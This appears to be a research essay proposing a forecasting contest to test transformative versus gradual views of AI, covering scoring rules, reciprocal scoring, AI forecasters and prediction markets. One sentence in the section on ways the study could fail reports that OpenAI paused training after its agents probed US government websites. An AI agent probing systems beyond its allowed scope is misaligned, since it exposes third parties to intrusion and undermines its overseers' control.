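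Supporters' personal forecasts also allow for the possibility that their view is wrong. Suppose a supporter is 75% confident in the transformative view and would give the event the gradual side's 20% if that view were wrong. If her personal forecast is 60%, her forecast assuming the transformative view is correct must be about 73%, because 0.75 × 73% + 0.25 × 20% is roughly 60%. If the event happened, the likelihood ratio between the views would be 3.7 using the 73% forecast, instead of 3 using the 60% forecast. The organizers should ask her for both forecasts.

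After a bad result, a group may say that its official forecast never represented the view. To discourage this, Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools agree in advance how much each possible result should change their minds. Outside reviewers would then mark down anyone who went back on the agreement without a testable reason.

### Winning on average and missing the event that matters

A view can have the better average score and still fail on the question people care about most. Suppose there are 20 questions, and none of the first 19 events happens. The gradual side gave each of those events a 10% chance, and the transformative side gave each 20%. The last question is whether explosive growth will occur. The gradual side gave it a 0.1% chance and the transformative side 20%, and it happens.

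The gradual side has the better average Brier score, 0.059 compared with 0.070. But if the questions are assumed to be independent, the likelihood ratios favor the transformative view by about 21 to 1. The two measures disagree because the logarithmic score gives far more weight to the gradual side's near-certainty that explosive growth wouldn't happen.

A logarithmic result like this can depend on a single very small probability. If the rules had raised every forecast below 1% to 1%, the odds would have been only about 2 to 1. Organizers often need such a limit to avoid infinite scores, and they should choose it before seeing any results. Tetlock and colleagues, for example, changed forecasts of zero to 1% because 65% of their forecasts were zero. There were so many zeros partly because the answer scale had no option between 0 and 10%.

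Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, recommend the logarithmic score for forecasts of rare disasters. The paper replies to Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme events, who had dismissed forecasting tournaments as useless for judging such risks. The tournaments that identified superforecasters used questions about events that the question writers thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers accept that nobody knows how far superforecasters' skill extends to much rarer events, but they argue that people who decide which disasters to prepare for are making probability judgments anyway, so it is worth trying to improve those judgments.

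A good record can also depend on a disaster not having happened yet. In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, while other forecasters gave it 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. If war had broken out, they would have scored worse on both the Brier score and the average logarithmic score (3.21 compared with 2.63, using natural logarithms).

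### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

The main claims of both views are about decades, but most questions in a contest have to resolve within a few years. There is little evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades. Many old long-range forecasts were too vague to grade. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which left open how accurate they had to be.

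Tetlock and colleagues had better material because they could use long-range forecasts whose outcomes were known by 2022. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments later identified superforecasters, had asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes.

On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 across the three periods, compared with 0.057 for other well-educated forecasters. The specialists' scores worsened from 0.02 over 5 years to 0.05 over 25, but remained better than the other forecasters' scores. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 and 0.092), and the error grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. Early accuracy therefore seems to last longer on topics where experts know something useful,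 but two topics are too few to establish this.

The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock had chosen slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Only 12% of the nuclear questions covering the full 25 years ended in a change. People who hold the transformative view expect a break from slow change, and the researchers suspect that accuracy fades faster when the rate of change jumps.

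A much larger study, *The knowability of the future* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), covers about a million resolved prediction-market contracts in twelve subject areas, over periods from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as the markets' probabilities implied, even early on, when little information was available. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the study also found systematic over- or underestimates in some highly consequential areas.

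This is good evidence that crowds can put sensible probabilities on many kinds of events. But forecasts can have the right frequencies without being informative. Someone who gave each of Tetlock's candidate countries a 12% chance of declaring nuclear weapons within 25 years would have matched the overall frequency without recognizing that Pakistan and North Korea were more likely to do so than Sweden. The study also doesn't cover forecasts over decades or show whether the people who do best on short-range questions also do best on long-range ones.

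Even a decisive short-range result may leave the long-range claim open. Suppose eight of the twelve independent events happen, and someone becomes 99.8% sure that the transformative side is right about how AI research will develop. If she thinks such research has only a 30% chance of leading to explosive growth, she should still put the probability of explosive growth at about 30%. To connect the early results to the long-range claim, the organizers need each side to forecast what would follow from those results.

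### Predicting another group's answers

Reciprocal scoring lets organizers score forecasters long before a question resolves. They divide forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, then score each person by how close their answer is to the other group's median. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for judging threats to humanity, where the true answer may never be available.

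If forecasters all expect each other to work hard and be unbiased, each one's best guess at the others' answer is her own best estimate of the truth. But the rule also rewards forecasters for agreeing on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful work. If all three say zero, none of them gains by being the only one to change. The researchers propose including forecasters known to be careful, so that the others expect a careful answer.

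They tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly offered participants prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. On the main measure, people trying to match the panel were about as accurate as those trying to match reality (median scores of −0.52 and −0.53, where lower is better), and both groups beat the lottery group (−0.34). Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against reality on a second measure, which used squared distance for all five percentiles instead of only the middle one, but this measure doesn't reward honest forecasts of the other percentiles.

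In another study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated in August 2020 how much 13 policies would reduce American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Without any new policy, the forecasters expected 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Actual deaths were about 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed.

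Reciprocal scoring works badly when forecasters think the other group is biased, which is common in disputes about AI. An economist who gives explosive growth by 2050 a 40% chance but expects the other group's median to be 5% will score best by answering 5%. LEAP's question about which scenario the panel would choose has a similar problem, because it rewards predicting colleagues' opinions. Private information makes the problem worse. The researchers suggest large teams, so that someone on the other team will probably find the same facts, but this doesn't help if the facts are known only inside an AI company.

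Reciprocal scoring can't show whether the transformative or gradual view is right, but it can test how well each side understands the other. The organizers could ask supporters of each view to predict the other side's median forecast for growth in 2050, then score those predictions as soon as everyone has answered. Each person should first record their own forecast, which the organizers can score once actual growth in 2050 is known.

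## A full design for the comparison

Nobody seems to have run a contest between the transformative and gradual views with agreed questions and a fixed scoring rule, but researchers have tried most of the parts in other studies. The leading supporters of both views seem willing, since they said in Asterisk that they were working together on metrics to distinguish the two futures.

| Step | Closest precedent | What would be new |
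|---|---|---|
| The authors of each view nominate forecasters, and a questionnaire sorts them | Rosenberg and colleagues recruited groups with opposing beliefs about AI risk | Sorting people by how they think AI changes society |
| Both sides approve the questions and resolution criteria | The joint article, in which both sides agreed on the wording | Practice rulings on imagined outcomes |
| Forecasters answer for one, two, five and ten years ahead | LEAP and Tetlock's long-range studies, which used several dates | Joint forecasts that connect the outcomes |
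| Each side predicts the other's answers | Reciprocal scoring | Using the predictions to test understanding |
| The organizers publish what would count as strong evidence | The 2025 AI forecasting survey, which recorded forecasts in advance | A threshold for choosing between two views |
| Other forecasters answer the same questions | The 2022 tournament, which included simple formulas | AI forecasters as entrants |

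### Choosing forecasters and questions

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* would each nominate 40 forecasters, so neither side could easily complain afterwards that the wrong people represented it.

The nominees then fill in a questionnaire about their beliefs, and the organizers ignore where they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor count as a supporter of their view anyone who accepts that a long chain of causes lies between better AI and its effects on society. But a person could accept this and still expect the whole chain to take five years. The questionnaire should therefore also include questions about speed, such as how long firms would need to reorganize around a very capable system.

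The organizers should fix the cutoffs before they read the answers. People who combine parts of both views would form a third group, which the organizers would score but leave out of the main comparison.

Each side would propose half of the questions. The other side could object to unclear wording but not to the subject. The logarithmic score makes this rule easier to accept, because a side that believes its own forecasts should expect to outscore the other on any question where their forecasts differ.

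Before approving a question, supporters of each side would separately decide how it should resolve under ten imagined outcomes. If they disagree about several, the question needs rewriting. This test could catch problems like the one in *Hurtling through 2026*, which revisits its author's prediction about whether AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI agents later found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the papers, so the author had to call the prediction ambiguous.

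Judges should not make forecasts in the contest they judge. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was in charge of resolution decisions and the scoring method for the 2025 survey. He also entered the survey, so he kept his name off the leaderboard. A contest with more at stake should have three judges. Each side would pick one, and both would have to accept the third.

### Collecting the forecasts

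The joint forecasts could start with the date when AI first doubles the pace of AI research. Each forecaster would divide 100% among five periods: the first year, the second year, years three to five, years six to ten, and later. They would then give the probability of each social or economic outcome, assuming the doubling happens in each period in turn.

For each outcome, a forecaster would give two conditional probabilities for one year ahead, one if the doubling has happened by then and one if it hasn't. There would be three for two years ahead, four for five years and five for ten years. That makes 14 per outcome, or 84 for six outcomes. The date of the doubling needs four more probabilities, since the fifth follows from the others. At two minutes each, the 88 answers would take about three hours, compared with eight hours for the Chicago Fed survey.

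Measurements of the same outcome at two and five years aren't independent evidence, so the organizers should calculate a separate result for each date and not multiply the four together.

People who haven't forecast before need practice at expressing uncertainty. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, mostly as ranges they were 90% sure of. He warned them in the subtitle of *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) that they were probably overconfident, although it was too early to grade the answers.

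After everyone has committed to a first set of forecasts, each side predicts the other's medians. Both sides would probably make mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Scott Alexander's reply to them misidentified their main disagreements, and that even after reading it several times, they couldn't tell how his view of AI's ability to forecast differed from theirs.

Suppose the transformative side guesses that its opponents give an event a 5% chance, when they actually give it 20%. The two sides would then discuss that question with a moderator before giving their final forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say this format has worked well for them. The organizers would publish the forecasts from before and after the discussion, so that readers could see whether it changed them.

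### Deciding in advance what would be strong evidence

A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 would be a reasonable threshold for strong evidence, because it limits how often the contest can mislead people. Let L be the ratio in favor of the transformative view. If the gradual side's forecasts are correct, the average value of L over all possible sets of results is

sum of (gradual probability × transformative probability / gradual probability) = sum of transformative probabilities = 1

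Because L can't be negative, its average would exceed 1 if it reached 20 more than 5% of the time. So if the gradual view is right, the chance of strong evidence for the transformative view is at most 5%, and vice versa. If the organizers use the joint forecasts, this limit holds even if they recalculate L after every question and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

The threshold of 20 to 1 may also be impossible to reach. When twelve answers depended on a single research speedup, for example, the ratio could never exceed 5 to 1. The organizers can check for this before the contest begins by simulating 10,000 sets of results from each side's forecasts and counting how many reach the threshold. If few do, they need questions whose answers depend on more varied causes.

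As Tetlock and colleagues propose, each side should also sign a statement of how much it would change its mind at various values of L. If both sides forecast worse than a simple trend line, neither should claim success, whatever the ratio between them.

### Superforecasters and trend lines

Including superforecasters would show whether people with no commitment to either view forecast better than both camps. They aren't neutral, though. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that short-term questions may teach forecasters to expect things to change more slowly than people think, which could mislead them about longer periods. That habit would also push them toward the gradual view.

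Trend lines also depend on choices, such as how much past data to use. METR's 80% time horizon was about 3.1 hours in May 2026. At the end of 2028 it will be about 67 hours if it doubles every seven months, or about 667 hours if it doubles every four. The organizers should enter one line based on the past two years and another based on all the available data, and publish the code for both before the contest starts.

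### AI systems as forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the comparison between superforecasters and the best system, which came from the company Cassi AI. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were around 0.15. The institute couldn't detect a difference in these comparisons, but that doesn't show that none exists.

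The institute was still relying on the superforecasters' answers from 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to object, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

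Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy betting odds on ForecastBench's "market questions", for which entrants can see the current price on a forecasting site. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants had done worse than the price they saw and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters' median and Cassi AI's system came closest, so equal scores on these questions may show only that both stayed near the price. This objection doesn't apply to ForecastBench's other questions, which come from sources such as economic statistics. In early results on those questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

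Live competitions show similar results. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth. But Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and that the questions covered only about four months. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI is now close to human performance, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he compares the tournament results to exhibition matches.

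The evidence is good enough to include AI systems in the contest but not to let their forecasts settle it. Of the 88 answers in the design, 84 are conditional forecasts, and AI seems to be worse at those. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

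AI systems can't easily stand in for supporters of either view. The institute's experts told Alexander that if someone asks an AI to forecast as a believer in short timelines, it raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the view implies.

An AI may also have learned more from one side's writings than from the other's. Its developer could have a stake in the answers, since some questions concern AI companies' revenue. There is little direct evidence about either bias, but the organizers can test how easily documents sway an AI by asking it the same question twice, once with each side's articles. If its forecast moves from 15% to 40%, they should report both numbers. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news articles made AI forecasts more accurate on some subjects and less accurate on others, partly because the systems gave rumors too much weight.

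AI systems should make their forecasts before the events happen. Developers often test them on past questions, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains how later information leaks into these tests. For example, a search for "January 6th" limited to documents from 2020 or earlier returns unusually political results, because the search system learned about the 2021 attack on the US Capitol during training.

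AI forecasts are inexpensive enough to repeat often. Alexander paid the company FutureSearch $8 for one forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A full set of 88 answers would cost about $700 at that price, so the organizers could run new models every month. They should keep the original AI forecasts as a separate entrant, since a model released in 2030 would know much more than people did when they made their forecasts in 2027. Each company should have only one official entry, so that it can't submit twenty and advertise the one that scored best by luck.

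The contest could also test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting, provided that the superforecasters work in teams with simple software tools.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a precedent for publishing expert, crowd and AI forecasts side by side. Its forecasters answered on different dates, so the later ones had seen more news. In this contest, everyone should answer in the same week.

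### Ways the study could fail

A benchmark may reach its maximum score or disappear before the deadline, as OpenAI's persuasion rating did during the 2025 survey. The organizers should prefer measures without a maximum, such as hours of work or economic output, and name a replacement for each benchmark in advance.

The comparison could also use long, realistic tasks, which *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends alongside benchmarks. In one such test, Carlini used Claude agents to build a C compiler (software that turns program code into machine instructions) that could compile the Linux kernel. In another, Claude ran a small office shop. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* acknowledges that these tests cover few cases and often need people to step in. Narayanan and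 Kapoor, who hold the gradual view, are among the researchers promoting these tests, so the transformative side should help choose the tasks.

Pauses and regulation could change the course of AI development, as events in 2026 suggested. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, it paused training again after its agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reports that the company also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

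After a long pause, the transformative side could say that its forecast had assumed none. To prevent this, forecasters should give probabilities for both cases. Suppose the transformative side sees a 25% chance of a pause lasting at least six months. It gives some event a 15% chance if there is a pause and a 75% chance if there isn't. Its overall forecast is then

0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 75% = 60%

The official result should use the overall forecast. Companies may pause because their systems have become dangerously capable, so excluding every world with a pause could remove the cases in which AI advanced fastest. Readers could still use the 15% and 75% to judge how much of a disappointing result a pause could explain.

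Some forecasters will leave the study. If 10% of the remaining group leaves each year, only about 14 of the original 40 will be there after ten years. The organizers can still score the first forecasts of those who left, because scoring a 2027 forecast in 2037 doesn't require its author's help. Departures could distort the updated forecasts more, because if people who did badly are more likely to leave, those who remain will look better than the original group. The organizers should therefore keep each absent member's last forecast in the group's average.

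A prize paid ten years later is a weak incentive. To someone who discounts the future by 10% a year, $1,000 paid in 2037 is worth $386 in 2027, and a person who expects superintelligence may value it even less. The study should pay an hourly rate for careful work, with immediate prizes for predicting the other side's answers and later prizes for short-range accuracy. A single prize for first place would reward exaggeration, because a bold forecaster has a better chance of finishing far ahead. The Metaculus Cup reduced this problem by dividing its $5,000 for human entrants in proportion to their points.

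Supporters may also redefine their view after a loss. The core of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis could survive almost any single result, and the *AI 2027* team often changes its expected dates. Each side should therefore publish a short statement of its view with its first forecasts and say which results would count against it. Later versions could enter the contest under a new name, but their scores wouldn't replace the original's.

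Finally, the study's funders may prefer one result. An AI company could gain from evidence that transformation is near, and so could a foundation that supports work on AI risk. A company that sells forecasts might want its own system to win. The best safeguard is to collect all the money before the contest starts, preferably from funders on both sides, and give them no say in the questions, judges or publication.

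### What bets and prediction markets would add

Two people can make a public bet in an afternoon, without recruiting 80 forecasters. Suppose one gives an event a 60% chance and the other gives it 20%. The first could pay the second 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and each would expect to gain 20 cents. A bet makes exaggeration expensive and leaves the loser little room to reinterpret the outcome.

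But the bet shows only that one person's probability is above 40% and the other's is below it. Someone who gave the event a 99% chance would accept the same contract. A single bet also can't show whether the winner understood AI better or was lucky.

People who bet on transformation and win may also have little use for the money, because AI may have made everyone rich or killed them. The usual remedy is for the skeptic to pay first. For example, the skeptic could pay $1,000 now and get $3,000 back in ten years unless explosive growth has begun. If the skeptic sees a 5% chance of that, the expected repayment is $2,850, a return of about 11% a year. A believer who gives explosive growth a 60% chance expects to repay only $1,200. Both should like the deal, as long as the skeptic trusts the believer to have $3,000 in ten years.

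Prediction markets let thousands of people trade such contracts and react to news immediately. But they combine everyone's beliefs into one price, so they can't show which side's forecasts were better. Long waits for payment also distort the price. If investors can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract with a 90% chance of paying $1 in ten years is worth about 61 cents today, unless the market pays interest.

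Alexander adds that most questions attract too little money to interest the best forecasters, and that traders exploit rules that don't match a question's ordinary meaning. Conditional markets can also mislead people about causes. Traders might think productivity will probably rise if AI speeds up research, but only because an investment boom would cause both. The study's conditional forecasts have the same limitation, but it matters less there because they are meant to test predictions, not to advise governments.

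Prediction markets are also becoming less independent of AI forecasters. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, one of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, and his co-founder expects AI systems to dominate such markets soon.

The organizers could open a market on the study's questions, using the same resolution criteria, and invite the leading authors to bet against each other. The market would record how opinion changed between the official rounds. It should open only after both sides have locked in their forecasts, so that nobody can copy the market price into their forecast.
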